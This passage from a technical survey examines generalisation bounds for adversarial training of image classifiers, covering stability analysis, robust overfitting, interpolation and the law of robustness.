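Both terms are ordinary squared losses of functions in the same class. The Rademacher complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the complexities of its two terms, which gives the factor of 2.

This argument requires the envelopes to belong to the class, and for a fixed type of model they usually don't. The simplest example is the class of linear functions w·x with no constant term. If each input coordinate can change by up to ε, their envelopes are w·x ± ε‖w‖₁, which do have a constant term. When every training input is zero, the linear functions all output zero, so the ordinary complexity is zero. The robust complexity is still positive because the worst-case loss depends on ‖w‖₁, so no constant multiple of the ordinary complexity can bound it.

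Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, compute functions made of flat pieces. Suppose such a network on two or more inputs has its highest value at a single point. Its upper envelope then takes that value on a ball around the point, and no finite ReLU network can reproduce the ball's curved edge. A larger network could approximate the envelope, but its complexity might be much greater.

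The class of all L-Lipschitz functions also fails to give a useful bound for images. Its complexity falls about as n^(−1/d), so with d = 3,072 inputs, halving the complexity takes about 2^3072 times as many examples. The same slow rate appears in the law of robustness, which concerns how steep a function must be to fit noisy data.

### Bounds for a specific architecture

Knowing more about a network's structure can remove the product of norms. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studied networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm for reconstructing a signal from a few noisy measurements, as in medical imaging. All the layers share one weight matrix. The bound on the robust gap grows roughly as

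√(N · depth · log(1 + ε))

where N is the number of rows in that matrix. Doubling the depth multiplies this by only 1.4, whereas in the bounds for general networks each extra layer adds another factor to the product.

However, Kouni defines the robust loss by a single-step attack and again assumes that the gradient has length at least κ. The guarantee covers reconstruction error under that attack. It does not cover the true maximum loss or classification.

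### Whether any of these bounds is non-trivial

All of the norm-based bounds are trivial for realistic image networks. The robust bound for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 is about 6 × 10¹⁰. It falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so reaching 1 would take about 10²⁶ images if the weights and margins stayed the same. In both papers, Xiao and colleagues describe finding smaller norm-based bounds as an open problem, for average loss as well as robust loss.

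The only non-vacuous robust bound they mention is a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with random weights (Mustafa and colleagues, 2023). A compression bound could also work for a single robust network, if the network can be compressed as far as a bound on average loss would require. A guarantee on the robust loss itself would also require an upper bound on the robust training loss, which an attack can't provide.

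## Do stability bounds carry over to the robust loss?

Capacity bounds don't account for training time, so they can't explain why robust test loss starts to rise partway through training. Stability bounds depend directly on the number of steps, but the proof of Hardt and colleagues fails for the robust loss, and the repaired versions contain an extra term that grows with ε and with training time. Some theorists think this term probably explains robust overfitting, but the evidence is weak.

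### The step that fails

In the stability proof, if the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, a step on an example that both training runs share doesn't increase the distance between their weights. The robust loss usually isn't smooth, because a small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation.

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts wx, and a training example with input 1 and target 1. The squared loss (w − 1)² is smooth. Now suppose an adversary can change the input by up to 0.1. If w is just below 1, the prediction is too low, and the worst input is 0.9, which lowers it further. If w is just above 1, the worst input is 1.1. As w passes 1, the slope of the robust loss jumps from −0.18 to 0.22.

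Suppose the two runs are at 0.9999 and 1.0001, and each takes a step of size 0.01. Both overshoot the kink at 1 and end up about 19 times as far apart. With the ordinary loss, the same step would bring them 2% closer together. The kink is also the minimum of the robust loss, so training moves towards it.

### A bound for any convex loss with kinks

Stability bounds still hold for convex losses with kinks, but they are weaker. If the loss is convex and its gradients have length at most L, a step of size α on a shared example increases the squared distance between the runs by at most (2αL)². Over T steps, this adds at most 2αL√T to the distance. The differing example adds 2αLT/n on average, as it does for a smooth loss. Bassily and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 2020 and showed that the √T term is unavoidable for general losses with kinks. Xing, Song and Cheng applied the bound to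 adversarial training in 2021.

With L = 1, α = 0.01, 50,000 examples and 500,000 steps, the kinks in the robust loss add 14 to a bound that is 0.2 for a smooth loss. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that the added term doesn't depend on ε. As ε goes to zero, adversarial training turns into ordinary training, but the bound doesn't improve.

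### Measuring the size of the jump

Xiao and colleagues therefore limit how far the gradient can jump. They call a loss η-approximately β-smooth if its gradients at any two weight vectors satisfy

‖gradient at w₁ − gradient at w₂‖ ≤ β‖w₁ − w₂‖ + η

The robust loss has this property if the ordinary loss is smooth in both the weights and the input. The worst inputs for w₁ and w₂ both lie within ε of the same x, so they are at most 2ε apart. If the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the input, switching from one worst input to the other changes the gradient by at most η = 2L_zε. In the one-weight example, L_z is about 2 near the kink, so η is about 0.4, the size of the jump.

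A step on a shared example can now increase the distance between the runs by αη. For a convex robust loss and a constant step size α of at most 1/β, the theorem is

expected gap ≤ LηαT + 2L²αT/n

The second term is the bound of Hardt and colleagues. The first comes from the kinks and doesn't contain n. With the numbers above, the first term reaches 0.2 at η = 0.00004. To keep it below 0.2 when ε = 8/255, L_z must be below about 0.0006.

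The first term is larger than it needs to be. One of Xiao and colleagues' own lemmas shows that when two gradients of a convex loss differ by more than η, the steps also pull the runs together. Applied to the squared distance, the lemma limits its growth on a shared example to 2α²η² per step. Adding up the steps gives

expected gap ≤ √2·Lηα√T + 2L²αT/n

The first term now reaches 0.2 at η = 0.02, which is 500 times as large. It also matches their lower bound up to a constant, since they construct convex losses where the distance between the runs grows at least as fast as ηα√T + LαT/n. So for convex losses, the worst possible effect of kinks grows with the square root of training time.

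This improvement relies on convexity, so it doesn't apply to networks. For non-convex losses with step sizes of at most 1/(βt), the bound of Xiao and colleagues is roughly LηT/β when n is large.

That bound doesn't contain n either, but this is partly an artefact of the proof. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, extending the burn-in argument to the whole run bounds the expected gap by T/n, whether or not the loss has kinks. So for a fixed number of steps T, the expected gap goes to zero as the training set grows.

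Later papers reuse the same argument. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends it to training spread over a network of computers, but only for convex losses. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, adds η per step instead of αη, which is a hundred times looser at α = 0.01.

### When to stop training

A stability bound covers only the gap, so choosing a stopping time also requires a bound on the training loss. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. By a standard result for convex losses, the robust training loss at some point in the run exceeds its minimum by at most D²/(αT) + L²α. Xiao and colleagues add this to their bound on the gap and find that the total is smallest at

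T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n))

With D = 10 and the other values as before, a smooth loss (η = 0) gives a stopping time of about 158,000 steps, with a robust loss at most 0.14 above the best possible. With η = 0.001, the stopping time falls to 31,000 steps and the bound rises to 0.66. This agrees with the practice of stopping adversarial training early. But T* minimises an upper bound, and the true loss could be lowest at some other time. D and η are also unknown for a network, so Xiao and colleagues suggest using validation data to decide when to stop.

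They also show that averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap. The same is true when η = 0, so this doesn't explain why averaging should help more with the robust loss. The bound depends on the learning rate schedule only through the sum of the step sizes. A learning rate that rises to 2α and falls back to zero therefore gives the same bound as a constant α, unless it allows training to finish in fewer steps.

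### Minimax training

Another approach is to assume that the worst case can't jump when the weights change slightly. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, study minimax problems, in which one set of variables minimises a loss while another maximises it. They assume the loss is strongly concave in the maximising variables, meaning that it curves downward in every direction by at least some μ > 0. The maximum then lies at a single point, which moves smoothly with the weights.

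Under this assumption the maximised loss is smooth, and the argument of Hardt and colleagues applies. For a loss that is non-convex in the weights, with step sizes of c/t, the bound grows as

T^(a/(a+1)) / n, where a = (ℓ/(2μ) + 1)·ℓc

and ℓ limits how fast the gradients change. A network's loss is not strongly concave in its input. As μ goes to zero, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes T/n, which holds for any training method that uses one example per step.

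Farnia and Ozdaglar's theory suggests that updating both sets of variables together, at similar learning rates, leads to better generalisation than solving the maximisation fully at each step. They tested this on generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. With one maximising step per minimising step, training and test losses stayed close on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of faces. With 100 maximising steps, a considerable gap opened between the losses after 30,000 of the 100,000 iterations.

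It would be risky to conclude from these experiments that adversarial training should use weaker attacks. They use one maximising network for all the examples, whereas adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image. The bound of Xiao and colleagues also gets worse with weaker attacks, by up to a factor of three in the η term.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, found an error in Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof. The proof treats the maximum of an average loss as if it were the average of separate maxima. The two differ when all examples share the maximising variables, but adversarial training uses the average of separate maxima by definition, so the error doesn't matter there.

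Lei and colleagues also proved bounds without assuming smoothness. If the loss is convex in the minimising variables and concave in the maximising ones, and each step updates both, the expected distance between two runs is at most 4αL(√T + T/n). Very small steps keep the √T term small. With about n² steps of size T^(−3/4), the excess loss falls as 1/√n. This result uses a weak measure, which averages over training sets before taking the maximum. Ignoring constants, 50,000 examples would require 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes over the data. Long training can therefore generalise well even when the loss is not smooth, at least in the convex–concave case.

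The experiments used two small datasets and a method that learns to rank positive examples above negative ones. Two training runs whose data differed in one example kept drifting apart throughout training, and larger steps increased the distance. This agrees with the bounds, but the experiments didn't test adversarial training.

### Bounds that depend on the data

Uniform stability considers the worst pair of training sets, so it can't distinguish easy data from hard data. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over training sets instead. For a convex robust loss, a constant step size and a single pass over the data, their bound is of order

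ηαLT + (σαLT + √η·αL^1.5·T + L√(αrT)) / n

where σ measures the noise in the gradients and r is the amount by which the initial robust loss exceeds the best possible one. Less noisy gradients and a better starting point therefore improve the bound. But they affect only the terms divided by n, and the term from the kinks is the same as before. Robust overfitting usually appears after about a hundred passes, and the result for several passes replaces the most informative quantities with worst-case ones.

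In the experiments, the robust gap of an 18-layer residual network grew as ε increased from 0 to 8/255, and was already large at 2/255. Wang and colleagues also altered the CIFAR-10 training and test images with poisoning attacks, which aim to ruin robust training. Several of these attacks reduced the robust gap on the altered data. The non-convex bound allows for this because it contains the final robust test loss, which poisoning can reduce on the altered data. But including this loss makes the bound partly circular, since evaluating it requires the loss it is meant to control.

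He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, derive stability from differential privacy, a limit on how much one training example can change the probability of any training outcome. They model the noise in the gradients as Laplace noise, which partly hides the effect of any one example. Their bound on the expected generalisation gap falls roughly as √(ln n)/n, where n is the number of training examples. It rises with the ratio of the largest gradient in adversarial training to the largest in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with a higher ratio had a larger generalisation gap, and it was easier to work out which images they had trained on.

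### Training methods designed to be stable

If kinks are the problem, a different training method might avoid it. Xing and colleagues proposed adding noise during training to smooth the loss. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, keep the robust loss but train two copies of the weights, w and u. Their method repeats two steps:

1. Train w for a while on the robust loss plus a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖², which keeps w near u.
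2. Move u part of the way towards w.

For a convex loss, the penalty makes the first problem strongly convex. Replacing one training example then moves the problem's exact solution by at most 2L/(pn), which is 0.00004 for L = p = 1 and 50,000 examples. The minimum value of the penalised training loss is a smooth function of u, even if the robust loss has kinks. The second step is in effect gradient descent on this smooth function, so it is stable too.

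The method also works for some non-convex losses. If the ordinary loss is smooth, adding a large enough multiple of ‖w‖² makes it convex at every perturbed input. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so adding the same multiple makes the robust loss convex too. If p is large enough and the first step finds its solution to within about 1/n, the gap is at most of order T^q/n for some q below 1. This bound has the same form as the one for ordinary training, with no extra term for the kinks.

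The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network under AutoAttack. The extra data are unlabelled images with guessed labels.

| Training loss | Standard method | Stable method |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| Adversarial training, extra data | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| TRADES, extra data | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The stable method adds less than one percentage point to adversarial training and about 3.3 points to TRADES. It also prevents the late fall in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But Xiao and colleagues report that averaging the weights during ordinary adversarial training gives similar robust accuracy, without any such guarantee. The second step of their method is also a form of averaging, so the experiments don't show that stability causes the improvement.

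Their toy experiment is also puzzling. They estimated the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian using a loss with kinks, and reported that the gap left by the standard method didn't converge to zero as they increased the sample to 100,000 points. In this problem, the training loss converges to the average loss for all weights at once, so the gap has to vanish for any training method. The reported gap probably includes some other error, such as noise from a finite test set.

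### Does instability explain robust overfitting?

The bounds are consistent with robust overfitting, but an upper bound that grows with training time doesn't prove that the loss grows. The lower bound of Xiao and colleagues doesn't prove it either, because it applies to the distance between two sets of weights, for specially constructed losses, and two networks can have very different weights and the same test loss. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their 2022 paper that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT.

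Their experiments partly support this. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and ε between 2/255 and 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε. Wei and colleagues also found that overfitting worsened as ε increased to 8/255. But wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because the share of wrong labels in Dong and colleagues' bound also grows with ε.

Experiments with extra data count against instability as the explanation. The 2024 paper treats robust overfitting and data shortage as separate problems, and suggests that robust test error would increase during training even with infinitely many examples. The T/n bound rules this out for the gap. When Wang, Pang and colleagues added 500,000 generated images without changing the number of updates, robust overfitting disappeared, even though the term LηαT does not depend on sample size.

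Kinks can't be the whole cause either, because ReLU networks also have kinks in their ordinary loss, and ordinary training rarely gets worse with time. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that the loss of very wide ReLU networks is close to smooth, so the kinks from perturbations could still matter more.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a different cause of robust overfitting, which is that the attack in standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy rather than looking directly for a misclassification. The paper instead uses an attack designed to push some wrong class's score above the correct one, while the network still minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate. This change eliminated robust overfitting in the experiments. The worst perturbation can still jump when the weights change, so if the result holds generally, jumps alone aren't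 enough to cause robust overfitting.

None of these papers proves a lower bound on the robust test loss itself for a loss that comes from perturbing inputs. Theorists would need such a bound to show that instability is the cause.

### Early-stopped shallow networks and exact dynamics

Some positive results don't use stability. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that adversarial training of shallow networks can reach the best possible robust test error if it stops early. The theorem covers general data distributions and perturbation sets, but it assumes an ideal attack that always finds the worst perturbation. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks whose weights are still close to their starting values, so it works even when the loss has kinks.

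In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) calculated the whole course of training for models that depend on the input x only through w·x, with Gaussian data and perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε. As the number of input coordinates grows, the random learning curve approaches the solution of a system of differential equations.

Linear regression shows how the robust loss changes training. Suppose the inputs have mean zero, and let V be the mean squared error without an attack. The attack adds ε‖w‖ to the size of every error. Since the errors are Gaussian, the robust squared loss is

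V + 1.6·ε‖w‖√V + ε²‖w‖²

The gradient of this expression is the same as for ordinary regression, except that the learning rate is multiplied by 1 + 0.8·ε‖w‖/√V and there is a penalty on ‖w‖² of strength ε² + 0.8·ε√V/‖w‖. The multiplier and the penalty strength both change during training. With ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 1, the multiplier is 1.08 when V = 1 and 9 when V = 0.0001, so the effective learning rate rises sharply as the fit improves.

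Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust model, even when the labels contain no noise. In ordinary regression without label noise, such a learning rate exists because the gradients shrink to zero as the model approaches a perfect fit. With the robust loss, each example still has an error of ε‖w‖ at a perfect fit. For small ε and equally scaled inputs, the loss also has a kink there, so gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps overshooting, as in the one-weight example.

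These equations describe the robust loss exactly in the limit, so they avoid the looseness of an upper bound. However, Sabelli's training procedure draws a fresh example at every step, so the model can't memorise a training set. The equations therefore can't show whether repeated passes over the same data cause robust overfitting.

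## Can a network fit its training data exactly and still be robust?

Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still have a low average loss. Whether they can also have a low robust loss depends on the data. If labels are noisy and the training points are close together compared with the size of the perturbations, no exact fit is robust. If the labels are right and the classes are far enough apart, a robust exact fit exists, but it may require a very large network, and training may instead find a fit that isn't robust.

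### Spikes around mislabelled points

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 of the 1,000 training labels are wrong. A classifier can fit all 1,000 labels and still be right everywhere except in an interval of width 0.000001 around each mislabelled point. These intervals cover 0.01% of the inputs, so the average error measured against the true labels is 0.01%.

If an adversary can move each input by up to 0.005, each spike is within reach of a stretch of inputs 0.01 wide. The robust error is then the share of inputs with at least one spike in reach, which is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Narrower spikes would lower the average error but not the robust error, because the classifier must still be wrong at the mislabelled points. More data raises the robust error, to 87% with 2,000 examples and the same share of wrong labels.

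In two dimensions, the spikes are harder to reach. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.005, it can reach each spike only from inside a square of area 0.0001, so 100 spikes give a robust error of 1%. For evenly spread inputs with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, the region from which it can reach a spike has a volume of about 10^−3694. Photographs are far from evenly spread, but images of different classes are usually much further apart than the perturbations used in experiments. A very narrow spike around one mislabelled photograph would therefore make few others vulnerable.

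Fitting noise can still do harm in high dimension, because a model may be unable to make such narrow spikes. For example, a linear regression might have 1,000 examples, label noise of variance 1, and a true pattern that depends on a few strong inputs. It might also have 100,000 weak inputs, each with variance 0.0001, that are unrelated to the label. The smallest weights that fit the noise exactly are spread over the weak inputs and form a vector of length about 10. They add only 0.01 to the mean squared error on new examples, because the weak inputs vary so little. But an adversary who moves the input by 0.1 in the direction of these weights changes the prediction by 1. This move is small compared with the input, since the vector of weak inputs alone has a length of about 3.2.

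Hao and Zhang proved in 2024 that, in linear regression, the exact fit with the smallest weights can have an average loss that approaches the best achievable while its robust loss grows to infinity. Their result covers only that fit, so a different exact fit could be more robust.

### When every exact fit is fragile

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, rule out robustness for every exact fit when the data have a fixed number of dimensions d. They assume that the inputs fill a cube fairly evenly and that the true function is smooth. Their robust loss compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the true value at the original input.

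Consider every model that passes within δ of each training label. If the true function is zero, each label is pure noise, so the model's value at a training point is at least |noise| − δ in size. An adversary who can change inputs by up to r can move a new input to any training point within that distance. The price of the close fit is therefore at least the average over inputs of

E[ max over training points within r of (|noise| − δ)² ]

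where the bracket counts as zero if |noise| is below δ. Peng and Yang prove that, up to constants, this is exactly what a close fit adds to the best achievable robust loss. For a small fixed δ, including an exact fit, the result depends on n·r^d, which is roughly the number of training points within reach of a new input.

- When n·r^d is close to zero, the extra loss is about n·r^d, so a small enough perturbation does no harm.
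- When n·r^d is about 1 or more, the robust loss no longer goes to zero as n grows.
- When n·r^d is larger than a multiple of log n, the robust loss grows like log(n·r^d), because the adversary can choose the noisiest of many points. Always predicting zero eventually does better.

A looser fit avoids the problem. If δ is at least a suitable multiple of √(log n), hardly any noise exceeds δ, and the model can be as robust as any other.

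In simulations, Peng and Yang fitted 80 noisy points from the curve x³ − x, with x between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error without an attack and with an adversary that can move x by 0.05.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | No attack | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Not exact | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within about 0.9 of each label | Loose | 0.072 | 0.203 |
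| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | Close | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a spiked kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second and third methods change the polynomial's value only at the training points, which has no effect on average loss. On another curve, with an attack of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 points lowered the polynomial's robust error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the spiked kernel's from 1.233 to 2.246.

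They also trained a network on the ordinary loss to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass over the data, its ordinary test error rose from 0.595 to 0.681 and its robust error from 1.313 to 3.042. The rise was smaller with seven inputs instead of two.

Peng and Yang conclude that networks that fit their training data cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. This conclusion is too strong for images. Ignoring constants, the harm to robustness becomes serious when the perturbation size r reaches n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With 50,000 examples and each coordinate running from 0 to 1, this threshold is 0.00002 in one dimension, 0.0045 in two and 0.34 in ten. For data spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, it is almost 1, far above 8/255. The theorem could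 matter for photographs if they effectively vary in only a few dimensions, but its assumption that the inputs fill a cube would then fail.

### Harm without noise

Fitting the training data exactly can raise a model's robust loss on new data even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear models with more input features than training examples. The paper allows only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged, so the true model has zero robust loss.

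In their regression model, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the true weight vector has length 1. The learner sees exact labels and trains without an attack. Split the learned weights into a part along the true weights and a sideways part of length s. If V is the mean squared error without an attack, the robust loss has the same form as in Sabelli's regression model, with s in place of the length of the whole weight vector:

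V + 1.6·ε·s·√V + ε²s²

The adversary can exploit only the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true weights, which has length s. With four times as many inputs as examples, the smallest weights that fit the data recover a quarter of the true weights and have s = 0.43. Their average loss V is 0.75, and their robust loss at ε = 0.4 is 1.02, slightly worse than the 1 from always predicting zero. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, so it doesn't fit the labels exactly. By the paper's formula, a penalty of strength 3 raises V to 0.81 but lowers the robust loss to 0.96.

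The improvement in this example comes from making the weights smaller, not from improving their direction. Halving the weights of the exact fit would give a robust loss of 0.94. Smaller weights can't explain a similar improvement in classification, because halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its decisions unchanged.

Donhauser and colleagues therefore also studied adversarially trained logistic regression, with perturbations of up to ε in each coordinate and a true classifier that uses only one input. The solution that training converges to was again not the most robust. Once the classifier was right on every perturbed training example, weakening the penalty much further increased both its ordinary and its robust test error. Early stopping helped, as a stronger penalty did, and it also improved the robust accuracy of small networks trained to tell 1s from 3s on a cleaned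 version of MNIST.

Fitting the training data exactly may reduce robustness when there are many more inputs than examples, because the examples are then nearly at right angles to one another. To give every example a wide margin, the classifier has to put some weight on inputs that matter only for individual examples. This raises the total absolute weight, and with it the damage from an attack that changes every input. A stronger penalty on the weights instead favours a good average margin, which takes fewer non-zero weights. In one simulation, flipping some training labels lowered the unpenalised classifier's robust error because it could no longer fit every example, but a well-chosen penalty still worked better.

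Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to label noise, but it also occurs in Donhauser and colleagues' model, where every label is correct. Label noise therefore isn't required for robust overfitting, at least in linear models. The true classifier in this model also fits all the training data, so the harm comes from the particular exact fit that training produces, rather than from fitting exactly.

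### The law of robustness

If two classes are at least 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists. One can give each input x the sign of

(distance from x to class B − distance from x to class A) / (sum of the two distances)

This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε and gives the right label at every point less than ε from either class. But its definition uses every point of both classes, and a network has to represent something similar with a limited number of parameters.

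Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the number of parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d inputs, and its mean squared training error is below the noise variance σ² by some amount g. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × (g/σ) × √(nd/p)

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n numbers. By this law, a fit with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes about nd, which is d times as many. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

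- The labels contain noise. Without it, a small smooth model might match the true function exactly.
- The weights are not enormous, and the model's output changes at a limited rate as they change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of a moderate number of groups that each do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs.
- The dimension d is large enough compared with the other quantities.

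Gaussian inputs, scaled to have length about 1, satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most about 2·exp(−dt²/(2L²)). For d = 3,072, L = 1 and t = 0.1, this bound is less than one in two million.

The proof starts with the chance that one fixed function fits random labels of +1 and −1. The function's mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry it reaches that label on a new input with probability of order exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n examples have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is of order exp(−nd/L²). For a class of N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times larger. With p parameters, ln N is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. The class is therefore very unlikely to contain a function that fits the data unless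 p is at least about nd/L².

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Taken literally, the law implies that a network with fewer parameters can't fit noisy labels on such images smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke expect the effective dimension of the images to matter, not the number of pixel values. If the effective dimension were 10, the value Salvatore and colleagues measured for natural images of one class, half a million parameters would be enough. So the law gives only a very rough estimate for real images.

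For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and estimate that a robust fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robust networks had in 2021. They describe all these comparisons as highly speculative.

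### Other distributions, and classifiers

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The lower bound then weakens to order √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. They point out that networks with a million parameters, far fewer than 154 million, can robustly fit the CIFAR-10 training images.

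They also prove that fitting noisy labels requires a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), however large the model, because with enough data, some training points with different noise must lie close together. The same crowding causes the difficulty in Peng and Yang's theorem, and it again disappears in high dimension. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072.

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten makes the constant ten times as large but changes no decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. It assumes isoperimetry and a finite class of classifiers, the best of which still makes some errors on new data. It proves that any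 classifier in the class whose training error is clearly below the best classifier's error rate on new data has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and plays the role of the number of parameters. A large average distance therefore again requires about nd parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with network width and rose together with test accuracy.

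### Why the law is not about robust test loss

The law links the training error to the steepness of the function, and neither determines the robust loss on new examples. One example is the function Bubeck and Sellke use to prove that their bound is nearly the best possible. It is a sum of bumps, one centred at each training point, with the height of that point's label and falling to zero at distance 1. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in high dimension, the typical distance between two points is about 1.4, so each bump is zero at every other training point. The function therefore fits any set of labels with a moderate slope and about nd parameters. But it outputs zero at almost every new input, so it does not generalise.

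The law also doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth, only that a small one won't be. A function can be very steep in one place far from all the data, which raises its Lipschitz constant but not its robust loss. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the Lipschitz constant and robust loss an open problem. They add that early stopping may avoid the whole difficulty, since a model whose training stops at the noise level doesn't have to fit the noise.

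### Small networks for the training set, huge ones for new data

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network may need to be much larger to achieve low robust loss on new data than on its training data. For n training points in d dimensions, split into two well-separated classes, a ReLU network with about nd non-zero weights can classify every perturbed training example correctly. The size needed for low robust loss on new data can grow exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

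In two dimensions, the construction is a row of points along a horizontal line, each moved slightly up or down. The upper points have one label and the lower points have the other, so the line separates them. A robust classifier can't use the line, because the adversary can push any point across it. It has to give the same label to a small region around each point, including the point's original position on the line. In d dimensions, the points form a grid on a flat surface, and any pattern of moves up and down is possible. A class of networks that contains a robust classifier for every pattern can therefore label the original grid in every possible way.

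With four positions per coordinate, the grid has 4^(d−1) points, and the VC dimension of the class must be at least that large. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows at most as the square of the number of parameters, so, leaving out constants, the networks need at least 2^(d−1) parameters. That is about a million for d = 21 and a trillion for d = 41. Li and colleagues prove that the growth is still exponential even if the classifier may fail on a small constant share of the points. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the size needed is exponential in k instead of d, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

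They suspect that this explains the poor robust accuracy of real networks on test data, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Most patterns on such a grid are random, so knowing the labels of some points doesn't help predict the others, and no network of any size could learn these patterns from a small sample. Images must be more regular, since networks with a few hundred million parameters already exceed 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Limited size also can't explain robust overfitting, because Rice and colleagues found that the same network was more robust earlier in training.

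Later work shows how the network size needed for a robust fit depends on the size of the perturbation. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the perturbation size as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between points with different labels. If ρ is below 1/(5n√d), for n training points in d dimensions, a robust fit takes only about √n parameters, the same as an ordinary exact fit. For CIFAR-10 that limit is about 0.00000007, so the result covers only minute perturbations. For larger ρ, some datasets require a first layer with a width of at least ρ² times the smaller of n − 1 and d. With ρ = 0.5 and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 768 units.

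A robust fit can require a larger network than an ordinary fit. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) uses this to explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks. If simple features are enough to fit the unperturbed images, the network learns those instead of the more complex features that would make it robust.

### Which exact fit training finds

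When many models fit the training data, the one that training finds depends on the optimiser and the architecture. Theorists call this preference implicit bias. Suppose every example is either x with label +1 or −x with label −1, where x has one strong coordinate of 1 and 100 weak coordinates of 0.1. Gradient descent from zero on the ordinary loss moves the weights along x. The weights are 0.5 on the strong coordinate and 0.05 on each weak one when scaled to give a margin of 1. Coordinate descent changes only the weight that reduces the loss fastest at each step, so it puts a weight of 1 on the strong coordinate and leaves the rest at zero.

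Both classifiers are always right without an attack. The absolute weights add up to 5.5 for gradient descent and 1 for coordinate descent. If an adversary can change each coordinate by 0.2, the worst-case margins are −0.1 and 0.8, respectively. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 would remove the difference in this example, because the attack can reverse every weak coordinate and using them no longer helps.

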